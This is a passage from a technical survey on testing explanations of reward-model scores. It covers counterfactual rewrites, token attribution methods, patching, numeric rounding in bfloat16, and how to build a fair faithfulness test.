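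Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, propose a correction: rewrite the response twice, so that both of the texts being compared carry the rewriter's side effects. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of y that has the property and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. For a response that has the property to begin with, the estimated effect is

δ = r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)),

and for a response that lacks it,

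δ = r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Neither formula uses the original response's score. RATE averages δ over a dataset to get the average effect of the property on the score.

The proof that this works rests on two assumptions. The side effects must follow the same distribution whether the rewriter is adding the property or removing it. And the score must be a sum, f + g, where f depends on the property and on content that the rewriter never touches, and g depends on whatever the rewriter may change by accident. The expected value of δ is then

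[f(with) + average g] − [f(without) + average g] = f(with) − f(without),

so the side effects cancel on average. They need not cancel for any single response, so one δ is a noisy explanation of one score.

Reber and colleagues checked the estimator on a property with a known effect. They used whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model, and added typos only to the reviews that started with one. In one example, 30 percent of the words had typos.

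| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, 0. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero as the share of misspelled words rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

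Double rewriting can also correct for a much larger unintended change. In another of the paper's samples, the original response asked the user to explain what "task rabbit" meant. When prompted to make the sentiment positive, the rewriter replaced this request with an answer, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108 on the scale of ArmoRM, a different reward model. The second rewrite made the sentiment negative but kept an answer, and scored 0.094. Double rewriting therefore puts the effect of sentiment at 0.014, less than half of the 0.031 from a single rewrite.

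Either assumption can fail. Suppose that lengthening a response always adds a correct fact worth 0.5 points, and that shortening it removes the fact. Both texts have been through the rewriter, but only the longer one contains the fact, so RATE's estimate for length includes 0.5 points that come from the fact. The toy scorer breaks the second assumption. If the rewriter adds a courteous closing to every text it rewrites, both texts have one. A courteous opening then appears to have no effect, although it would be worth 2 points without the closing. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient conditions and do not claim that real rewriters meet them exactly.

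Some properties, such as sentiment, also don't apply to every text. Reber and colleagues had a neutral question about folding clothes rewritten twice to change its sentiment, and it ended up as a question about whether the user wanted them "frustratingly square".

On existing reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short responses gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported preference for length may come from other differences between the responses.

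Even a well-measured effect isn't necessarily a shortcut, because people may like the property. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewriting to exaggerate five features of responses, then asked people to judge 100 of the resulting pairs for each feature. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. They disagreed on only about 15 percent of the pairs that tested list formatting, since people often preferred the lists too.

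### Explanations that must pass a test

Jiang et al. and Reber et al. start from a property that somebody has named. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model to propose the properties. Given a prompt with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response, the model writes short explanations of the difference, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

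The explainer first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 response pairs. It then writes several candidate explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and another language model tests each candidate with two edits. One edit adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and the other removes the feature from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. Candidates that pass both tests serve as good examples, and an equal number of the remaining candidates serve as bad ones. Direct Preference Optimization then uses pairs of good and bad examples to train the explainer to favour the good ones.

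Requiring both tests gives some protection against side effects. Suppose the feature is worth e points in either response, and rewriting itself changes the score by s points whether the edit adds or removes the feature. Adding the feature then changes the score by e + s, and removing it changes the score by −e + s. The first change is positive and the second negative only if e is larger than the absolute value of s. Half the difference between the two changes is e, so a developer who has run both tests could also recover e, much as RATE does.

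He and colleagues evaluated the explainers on 300 new pairs per reward model, with three explanations for each pair. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed both tests when the explainer was Qwen3-4B. In the first column of results, GPT-4o picked three of Jiang and colleagues' attributes for each pair, and in the second it wrote its own explanations.

| Reward model | Listed attributes | GPT-4o | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after both stages |
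|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

Feedback from the reward model helps, but more than half of the explanations still fail at least one test after both stages. A developer should therefore run the edits on any explanation that matters.

The tests are also easy to pass because only the sign of each change counts. If the signs were random and independent, both would be right a quarter of the time. The choice of responses may make passing even easier. Each pair has a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response, so an edit that merely disturbs the text could push both scores towards the middle, which passes both tests.

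The sample edits can change more than the intended attribute. One prompt asks why cattle can fly. The lower-scoring response rambles and at one point gives cattle "wings or the ability to fly". An edit meant to make it answer directly put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the edit also supplied a clear, correct answer that the response had lacked. The opposite edit moved the answer in the higher-scoring response from the beginning to after the explanation, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. That 1.3-point drop is probably closer to the effect of answering first.

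In a second example, the feature was asking the user which type of wave they meant. The edit added such a question and raised the score by 2.5 points, but it also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. Removing the feature from the better response lowered the score by only 0.3 points. He and colleagues present both examples as representative of an evaluation in which two language models gave the edits average ratings above 9 out of 10. High ratings evidently don't guarantee that an edit changed only one thing.

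### Surface edits by rule

Editing with fixed rules avoids adding a rewriter's own style. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) uses such rules during training to measure how much a reward model depends on presentation. The rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repeated sentences, shorten padded answers and replace flattering or overconfident phrases. They apply only to the response that people preferred, y_w, and not to the other response, y_l.

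If m is the original margin and m_k the margin after the k-th of K edits, the sensitivity of the pair is

(1/K) Σ_k |m − m_k| + μ · (share of edits with m_k < 0).

The first term is the average size of the change in margin. Because y_l stays the same, its score cancels, so the term equals the average size of the change in y_w's score. The second term is the rate of preference flips, weighted by μ. During training, pairs with high sensitivity get less weight.

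For explanation, it would be better to report the two terms separately and keep the sign of the change, which shows whether the formatting was helping or hurting. The flip term depends only on whether the margin is negative after the edit, so a pair that the model already ranked wrongly counts as a flip even if the edit has no effect.

The rules keep an edit only if it preserves at least 55 percent of the original tokens for ordinary text, 75 percent for code and 85 percent for mathematics, where it must also preserve every number. Word overlap is a rough guide to meaning. Dropping "not" from "The capital is not Lyon" would reverse the meaning but keep four of the five words, so the edit would pass the check for ordinary text. Liu, Miao and colleagues acknowledge that some edits may remove useful information or leave part of the shortcut in place.

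### Changes nobody was looking for

Automatic checks reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses similar rewrites to study language models that act as judges, finds that a rewrite that passes its checks can still either change the content being judged by accident or change some other property as well as the intended one. The paper's analysis allows for imperfect rewrites as long as these errors have a small effect compared with the intended change.

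A developer can roughly estimate how much incidental rewording affects the score by asking the rewriter for a version that changes nothing of substance and scoring that too. If such rewrites typically move the score by half a point, a 0.3-point effect from an edit is weak evidence that the intended change affected the score. Comparing the length, punctuation and formatting of the two versions also helps, since changes in these are easy to miss when reading for tone.

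A harder limit is that an edit tests only the property that a person or language model thought to change. Fifteen tested attributes can all have small effects while an untested sixteenth has a large one. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) widens the search by having a language model repeatedly suggest and refine possible biases. It found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours responses with redundant spacing. None of the lists above includes spacing, and if a rewriter tidied it up while changing the tone, the score could fall for a reason unrelated to tone.

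## Do attributions predict the effect of edits?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether token attributions predict the effect of edits on a reward model's score. A direct test would compute token attributions for a response, rewrite the same passages fluently, and compare the predicted changes in score with the real ones. RATE and the paired edits of He and colleagues use fluent rewrites, but they measure the effects of properties described in words, not of the tokens that an attribution method ranks highest. Wu and colleagues report how well language models train on their gradient estimates of token effects, but not how closely those estimates match the effects of real replacements. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the internal components of reward models and from other kinds of language model.

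### Contributions and swaps inside two reward models

Nadaf ran the test closest to this question, on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has two components, attention and an MLP (a small network that processes each position separately), for 64 in total. Nadaf compared the size of each component's contribution to the score, measured at the last token, with the effect of patching that component. To patch a component, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred response, replaced the component's output at every position with its output for the other response, and recorded how far the score moved.

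If the components with large contributions also had large effects, the rank correlation would be close to 1. Nadaf found these values instead.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

For Skywork on helpfulness, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching them barely changed the score. Patching the first layer's MLP moved it by 30.31 points.

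Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy in the network, where parallel paths can make up for a missing late MLP but not a missing early one. This can't explain the mismatch at the last MLP, because only the final normalization and the scalar head come after it. Perhaps the last MLP contributed about the same amount to both responses, so the swap changed little. Or the swap may not have lined up the last tokens of two responses with different lengths.

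The 30-point effect is also suspicious because replacing the entire response would change the score by only the margin, which averaged 6.4 points for Skywork's helpfulness pairs and between 4.5 and 9.4 points across four categories. Swapping one component combines the words of one response with the early processing of another, and a 30-point change suggests that this probably pushed the network outside its normal range. Nadaf's library includes a version of patching that flags such cases, and the comparison would be worth rerunning with it.

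The sample is also tiny, since each correlation in the table comes from a single pair. Patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for the attribution. The result is a good reason not to treat a contribution as an effect, but it is weak evidence that the two are negatively related and provides no direct evidence about tokens.

### Fluent edits on a text classifier

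Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested attributions with fluent edits, but on a language model that labels texts rather than a reward model. The model, Gemma-2b, read a film review or a news item and produced a label such as "positive". Each attribution method ranked the tokens by how much they favoured that label over the model's second choice. Another language model then rewrote the top 10 percent of tokens to suit the second choice. If the label didn't change, it rewrote the top 20 percent, and so on up to 50 percent.

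Edits guided by a more faithful ranking should flip the label with fewer changes. The table gives the average percentage of tokens rewritten for a fine-tuned Gemma and one of the three editing models, counting failures as 50%.

| Ranking method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 33.4 | 31.0 | 42.6 |
| Zeroing one token at a time | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
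| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| SHAP with the Shapley kernel | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

Integrated gradients did no better than chance, but the test was unfair. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20 steps, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five. They also rescaled the attributions for the two labels before subtracting one from the other, so the results no longer satisfy completeness.

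The good results for the gradient's length make sense because the editing model chooses new words to produce a target label, rather than only removing words. A large gradient marks a place where the right change would move the output a lot, regardless of how much the current word contributes. If the same holds for reward models, the gradient's length could help a developer find where an edit would change the score, but it wouldn't show how much the existing words contribute to it.

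The experiment also shows why fluency matters. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a text as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99 percent of the original sentences. For a Gemma model without the task-specific fine-tuning, deleting the top-ranked words made 20 to 81 percent of the short reviews abnormal, depending on the attribution method. Replacing those words with a mask token made 93 to 99 percent abnormal, while fluent rewriting made 1 to 11 percent abnormal.

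For the fine-tuned model, hardly any altered text counted as abnormal. This is only limited reassurance about reward models, which are also fine-tuned, because fine-tuning may have made the model worse at telling broken text from normal text without making its outputs on broken text any more meaningful.

### A limit on methods with baselines

There is also a theoretical reason for caution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

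Let t be the strength of a courtesy, with t = 0 at the baseline and t = 1 in the response. One scorer gives 2·min(1, 2t) points, and another gives 2 points for every t. The courtesy's attribution is 2 in the first scorer and 0 in the second, but toning the courtesy down to t = 0.6 changes neither score. The scorers differ only below t = 0.5, a range that affects the attribution but that this edit doesn't reach.

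Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any attribution value can occur with any behaviour near the input, provided the model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are. Predictions about nearby edits based only on the attribution are therefore not guaranteed to beat random guessing. The theorem doesn't cover edits that reach the baseline. Removing the courtesy completely does lower the first score by 2 points and the second by 0. But many fluent edits remove only some of the courtesy, such as replacing a warm phrase with a cooler one.

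This is a worst-case result, and a particular reward model may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on tables and images, but not on text. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. Plain gradients could do better on simple tables but not on images. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly, which for a reward model means making the edit and scoring the result.

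### Redundant passages

Attributions and edits sometimes disagree even when neither is wrong. Each method correctly predicts the effect of a different kind of edit to the toy response's redundant courtesies. The table shows what happens when a fluent rewrite removes one or two parts of the response.

| Parts removed | Actual drop | Leave-one-out's prediction | Integrated gradients' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
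| Opening | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Closing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opening and closing | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Opening and fact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Leave-one-out is wrong in only one row, but that row contains the scorer's main shortcut. Integrated gradients gets that row right and three others wrong. Leave-one-out would do better on a test that used only single edits, and integrated gradients on one that removed both courtesies together.

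### Properties with no location

An attribution assigns a number to each token, but some properties, such as the order of its parts, belong to the response as a whole. Suppose a scorer adds 1 point when the answer comes before the explanation. Moving the answer to the end lowers the score by 1 point, but the attributions can't predict this because every token is still there. Deleting the answer also loses the point, so leave-one-out attributes 1 point to the answer, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the scorer rewards the answer's content.

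Heat maps can also hide the effect of length, because it is spread over every token. If a reward model adds 0.01 points per token, a 300-token response gets 3 points for its length. Leave-one-out correctly gives each token 0.01, which is barely visible next to a phrase worth 0.5. But tightening every sentence until the response is half as long lowers the score by 1.5 points, as much as removing three such phrases. A test that edits only the top-ranked spans would miss this length effect.

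Tone is also spread over many words, so changing it in only one place can make a reply inconsistent. Making a single sentence formal in a casual reply might therefore lower the score, even if the reward model gives formal replies higher scores.

A flat attribution, where the ten highest-ranked spans account for only a small part of the total, is a warning sign. It then makes sense to also test edits to the whole response, such as shortening or reordering it.

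Attributions to positions inside the network can be even harder to turn into edits. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave text-generating models stories about ethical disputes, with and without a suggestion that the story's author was in the wrong. They trained a small module to shift the hidden states halfway through the network so that the model's next-word probabilities under one prompt matched those under the other. They then used integrated gradients to find the positions where the shifts mattered most.

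In a Gemma model, 29.5 percent of the four-space indents were among the top 5 percent of positions. Swapping the original model's hidden states at whitespace and at the question also moved its outputs towards those for the other prompt. Those positions therefore affect the outputs, but probably because they hold information from elsewhere in the text, so rewriting the whitespace itself would be the wrong edit to test.

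### Edits too large for a slope

Gradient estimates can fail because replacing a word is a large change. Suppose a scorer rewards moderate flattery but penalizes excess, with r = 2u − u², where u is the amount of flattery. At u = 1.5, the score is 0.75 and the slope is −1, so the gradient estimate for removing all the flattery is a gain of 1.5 points. The actual effect is a loss of 0.75, because the score at u = 0 is 0. The slope correctly predicts that slightly less flattery would raise the score, but it gives the wrong sign for the full edit.

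Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the same problem for internal components of text-generating models. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate what patching a component would do. They add the next term of the Taylor series, so that the estimated change in output M is

∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change to the component and H is the Hessian. For the flattery example, the extra term is ½ × (−2) × 1.5² = −2.25, and 1.5 − 2.25 gives the correct −0.75. The size of the second term divided by the size of the first is a measure of reliability. Here it is 1.5, a clear warning that the slope alone can't be trusted.

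Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the plain gradient estimate's error was between 7 and 69 percent. The table shows four of these combinations. In the name task, the model predicts which of two people a sentence will mention next.

| Model and task | Gradient only | With the second term | Second term, five steps |
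|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction usually helps, though not much on factual recall. For Pythia, a single correction overshoots because the change is too large for even a curve to approximate well. The last column shows the results of dividing the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one.

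Taking several steps also helps with the toy response whose only courtesy is an effusive opening (a = 2), where the slope and curvature are both zero. Five steps from 2 to 0 start at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, where the slopes are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2. Each step covers 0.4, so the estimated drop is 0.4 × (2 + 2) = 1.6, much closer to the true drop of 2.

Most of the error in Zhang and Wang's experiments came from the network after the patched component, not from the component itself. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Every layer comes after the token embeddings, so token attributions probably have the same problem, although Zhang and Wang didn't test them.

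For tokens, however, correcting the estimate is rarely worthwhile, because the correction takes more computation than replacing the token and measuring the change in score directly. It seems better to use the gradient to choose which tokens to check, then replace those and measure the change. Screening by gradient can still miss something important. In GPT-2, the attention head with the seventh-largest true effect ranked only 27th by the gradient estimate.

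### How much text remains

Even a test that intervenes on the text can be misleading if it removes more text for some attribution methods than for others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a measure that keeps each input word with a probability equal to its attribution, which must lie between 0 and 1. It zeroes the embeddings of the other words and records how close the output stays to the original.

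The faithfulness score is flawed because a method with higher attributions keeps more words. On long film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089. The random attributions appeared more faithful because they left more of the review intact.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's attributions to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, one method gives four words the values 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps 29 percent of them on average and the second 45 percent. Squaring the second set of values gives the first, so both methods then keep 29 percent.

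With this correction, every method beat random attributions on average at keeping the output close to the original. On short reviews, though, most methods did so only when at least half the words remained. The methods did worse on a companion measure, in which highly ranked words are removed and a larger change in the output is better. On that measure, random attributions beat three of the eight methods for one language model and two for another.

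Controlling the amount of text is especially important for reward models because their scores may depend on length. A method that tends to select long spans could appear to identify important content only because it selects more text. Pramanik and colleagues also use deletion curves, for which they remove tokens in order of attribution. Removing the same number of tokens for each method avoids the problem, but the remaining text is often broken.

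### A fair test

A fair test needs a set of edits and an error tolerance chosen in advance. Madsen and colleagues define an attribution as faithful for a given family of interventions if it predicts the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance. They also require that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Fluent rewrites come closer to meeting this requirement than deletions do, because reward models train on fluent responses.

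The test could work as follows.

1. Take 200 pairs of long responses with a range of margins. Divide the higher-scoring response in each pair into clauses or sentences, and add up the token attributions in each span.
2. Choose the five spans with the largest attributions, positive or negative, and five random spans of about the same lengths.
3. Have a language model rewrite each span twice, without telling it which spans are random. One rewrite removes the span's particular content but keeps its length and grammar. The other keeps the content and changes only the wording.
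4. Score the response with each rewrite, one span at a time. Then rewrite the top spans in pairs and all together, and score those versions too.
5. For each edit, subtract the score of the version without the content from the score of the reworded version, and compare the result with the attribution.

Im and colleagues used a similar selection, removing the learned shifts at the five highest-ranked positions and at five random ones in each text. The median rank correlation between attribution and effect was 0.58 for the Gemma model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model. Ranking the positions by the size of the shift alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the attributions added information. This is encouraging, but the attributions and removals both concerned the same learned shifts, which makes the effects easier to predict than those of fluent edits. For text, the equivalent control would be ranking the spans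 by length alone.

Mixing top-ranked and random spans makes a high correlation easier to reach. If the five top spans all have larger effects than the five random ones, the correlation averages 0.76 even when the order within each group is arbitrary. The correlation among the top five is therefore worth reporting separately. A single response is also weak evidence, because with ten spans, correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of about 0.33 around zero. Averaging over 200 responses reduces this to about 0.02.

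Sign agreement, the share of edits that move the score in the predicted direction, also needs a baseline, because removing content from a good response usually makes it worse. If 80 percent of the edits lower the score, a method that gives every span a positive attribution will be right 80 percent of the time.

Removing a span should reverse the preference if the span's attribution is larger than the margin. The test should report how many of the predicted reversals happen and how many of the actual reversals the method predicted. When several spans are edited together, the predicted change in score is the sum of their attributions.

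Completeness shouldn't count as evidence of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that some evaluations use it that way, though complete methods pass such a test by construction. Comparing against leave-one-out is a more demanding test. If integrated gradients predicts the effects of the fluent edits no better than deleting the spans does, there is little reason to use it for this purpose.

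The single edits in this design require 4,000 rewrites. Scoring them would take less than five minutes at the speed Liu and colleagues measured, so most of the work would be producing and checking the rewrites.

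## How reliable are attributions for long responses?

Suppose an 800-token response scores 4 points higher than another. If the difference is spread evenly across its tokens, each one accounts for 0.005 points. An effect this small is hard to measure, and rounding in the stored scores can erase it.

### Effects smaller than the rounding

Developers often run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits of precision. Between 8 and 16, it can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so an exact score of 12.02 becomes 12. If deleting a token lowers the exact score to 12.015, the rounded score is still 12, so the token's leave-one-out value is 0.

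Rounding can also exaggerate an effect. An exact score of 12.033 rounds up to 12.0625. If deleting a token lowers the exact score to 12.028, the new score rounds down to 12, so the token gets a value of 0.0625, more than 12 times its real effect. Every other token with the same real effect gets the same wrong value, because every comparison starts from the same original score. For 800 such tokens, the values would add up to 50 points instead of 4.

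Repeating the measurement won't reveal rounding errors, because a deterministic model makes the same ones every time. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, loaded five open models in bfloat16 and ran their deletion tests five more times, with exactly the same results. A better check is to repeat a few deletions in float32, whose steps between 8 and 16 are about a millionth of a point. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, has steps of 0.0078 in that range, which is still too coarse. Float32 takes twice the memory, but the whole network should use it, because converting only the final score can't restore digits lost in earlier layers.

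The arbitrary zero point of the score cancels from exact differences, but it affects how much rounding error they contain. The steps in bfloat16 are only 0.0039 between 0.5 and 1, and they are larger for larger scores. If two reward models had identical preferences but one scored around 12 and the other around 0.7, leave-one-out values would therefore be much less precise for the first.

Deleting longer spans also makes the rounding error smaller relative to the effect. If 40 tokens together contribute 0.2 points, rounding the two scores can change the difference by at most 0.0625, just under a third of the effect. For a 200-token passage that contributes 1 point, the error is at most about 6 percent. Gradient estimates largely avoid this problem because they don't subtract two large scores. Near 0.005, the steps in bfloat16 are about 0.00003, so the estimate isn't rounded to zero, though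 rounding errors still accumulate across the layers.

### Cancellation, early tokens and cost

Positive and negative attributions can cancel, so a small percentage error in either can be large relative to the total. If attributions of +30 and −26 sum to 4 points, a 5 percent error in the positive part is 1.5 points, more than a third of the total. A completeness check may miss this error, because errors of opposite sign also cancel.

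Long responses are often redundant, so leave-one-out misses passages that matter. Attribution can also concentrate on early tokens regardless of their meaning, as *Jacobian Scopes* found for integrated gradients. In a long response, this leaves even less attribution for the hundreds of later tokens.

Doubling a response's length also roughly quadruples the computation for leave-one-out, because it doubles the number of single-token deletions and roughly doubles the work for each. Integrated gradients scales better but still takes a lot of computation. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, used it with 50 steps on each of 817 worked solutions to mathematics problems. This took about 7 GPU-hours, nearly as many as the 8 needed to fine-tune the same 7-billion-parameter model.

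### Short and long film reviews

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared attributions on short and long texts, using language models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The short texts came from the SST-2 dataset and the long ones from IMDB, cut off at 512 tokens. For each text, they kept the 20 percent of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts, excluding words that give away the label. They call this replacement infilling, but the result isn't fluent. In their example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous a seductive an".

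They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. A method's win rate is the percentage of these sets that preserve less of the original prediction than the method's top-ranked tokens do, so 50 percent is chance. The table shows the win rates.

| Model | Short: attention, deletion | Short: attention, infilling | Short: gradient, deletion | Long: attention, deletion | Long: attention, infilling | Long: gradient, deletion |
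|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 56.0 | 44.0 | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 | 45.5 | 41.8 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 | 52.7 | 42.4 | 71.3 | 91.8 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 51.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 75.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 94.9 | 96.3 | 91.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 | 56.1 | 47.4 | 83.8 | 89.8 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 | 53.9 | 40.5 | 84.6 | 80.5 | 70.2 |

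On short reviews, gradients did worse than chance for five of the seven models. In several sample sentences, the gradients of Llama 3.1 8B ranked the opening "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous", so the early-token problem also occurs in short texts.

On long reviews, attention had a higher win rate with infilling than with deletion for four of the seven models, and the gap was more than 20 points for the two Llama models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves badly damaged text, while infilling at least keeps its length. This can't fully explain the gap, because the random sets are damaged in the same way. But if a model's output on 80 scattered tokens depends mostly on how broken the text is, it matters less which 80 tokens remain, and the win rate moves towards 50 percent. Deletion damages short reviews less, since "gorgeous seductive" still makes sense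 on its own.

The two attribution methods also perform more alike on long reviews. With deletion, attention's average lead over gradients falls from 10 points to 4. A fifth of a 20-token review is 4 tokens, so missing one adjective can decide the result. In a 400-token review it is 80 tokens, and the two methods could choose quite different sets that both contain plenty of praise. Similar win rates therefore don't mean that the methods select the same tokens.

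Win rates can also rise with length even when the attributions are no better. Suppose tokens' contributions vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the tokens a method chooses contribute 0.2 more on average than random ones. The method beats a random set about 61 percent of the time with 4 tokens in each set, and about 90 percent of the time with 80, because the small advantages add up faster than the random differences. The high win rates on long reviews are therefore weak evidence that any single token's attribution is right.

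I would not conclude from this that the choice of method stops mattering on long texts.

 

A separate test on BERT suggests the opposite. On short reviews, LIME's top-ranked tokens preserved the prediction best (0.617 on a scale where 1 means fully preserved) and the gradient's preserved it worst (0.394). On long reviews, the gradient scored highest at 0.519, while LIME scored 0.182 and integrated gradients 0.149. Basu and Chakraborty also report that attention and gradients differ by at most 2.1 points on long reviews and by up to 11.8 on short ones. Those differences were measured only on GPT-2, which classified no more than 42 percent of the long reviews correctly under any of the few prompts tested.

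### Do different models depend on the same words?

Chlenski and colleagues asked whether an open model's attributions can explain a closed model. They gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families short passages with true-or-false questions. They deleted one sentence or one word of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" over "false". They measured agreement between two models by the squared correlation of these changes, which is 1 if the two models' values have a perfect linear relationship and 0 if they have none.

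| What they compared | Median agreement over pairs of models |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | .718 |
| Effects of deleting sentences | .451 |
| Effects of deleting single words | .168 |

The figure for sentences includes deletions of the question and the instructions. Deleting the question moves most models away from their original answers, which produces some agreement whatever the passage contains. For sentences of the passage alone, the agreement was .404. Shuffling the effects among comparable sentences reduced it to .017, so most of that agreement concerns content.

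Chlenski and colleagues rule out random variation between runs as the reason for the drop from sentences to words, because the drop is just as large among the open models, whose results repeat exactly. But results that repeat exactly can still contain rounding error. The open models ran in bfloat16, and single words have the smallest effects, so rounding may account for part of the drop. Running the word deletions again in float32 would show whether it does.

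Low agreement between two models shows that a word-level explanation of one is a poor guide to the other. A developer who can't run leave-one-out on a closed reward model therefore shouldn't assume that an open one depends on the same words. Each leave-one-out value can still correctly describe its own model, because two models can reach the same answer from different words.

High agreement doesn't show that attributions are right either, and attention is the clearest example. The models' average attention weights agreed at .904, far more than their leave-one-out values did. Yet one model's attention explained only .002 of the variation in the signed effects of deletions and about .20 of the variation in their size (.136 for sentences of the passage alone). Attention may therefore help to find text that matters, but it gives almost no information about whether that text raises or lowers the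 output.

Agreement was much higher when one sentence clearly dominated. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen 2.5 14B's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, that model and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the other prompts. Chance was 29 percent in the top third, so these passages typically had only three or four sentences. A long response with many small effects is a harder case than anything in this test.

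### Combining tokens into spans

Since single tokens have small effects, it often makes sense to report attributions for sentences or paragraphs. Removal methods can delete the whole span and score the result. Gradient and attention methods produce a value for each token, so getting a value for the span requires combining them.

Adding up the attributions of several tokens makes random errors smaller relative to the total. Suppose each token's true value is 0.005 and its estimate has an independent error of about 0.01. For one token, the error is twice the value. Over 25 tokens, the values add up to 0.125, but the errors partly cancel and total only about 0.05. Errors that all the tokens share don't cancel.

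The simplest way to score a span is to add its token values, which preserves completeness but tends to favour long spans. Taking the mean corrects for length, but the results no longer add up to the difference in score. Walker and Ewetz (2025) average token values to score sentences in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. They also set negative values to zero, because their method passes influence along a chain of generated sentences and negative values would make the sign flip repeatedly. For a reward model, this would erase the negative values of passages that lower the score.

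Wang and colleagues use two other measures. For a segment of N tokens with attributions A_i,

strength = Σ|A_i| / √N, and consistency = |Σ A_i| / Σ|A_i|.

Wang and colleagues use integrated gradients to compute attributions for the probability of the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Consistency is 1 if all the attributions have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. They ignore the sign when they measure strength because a failed attempt may lower the probability of the correct answer and still help the model find the solution.

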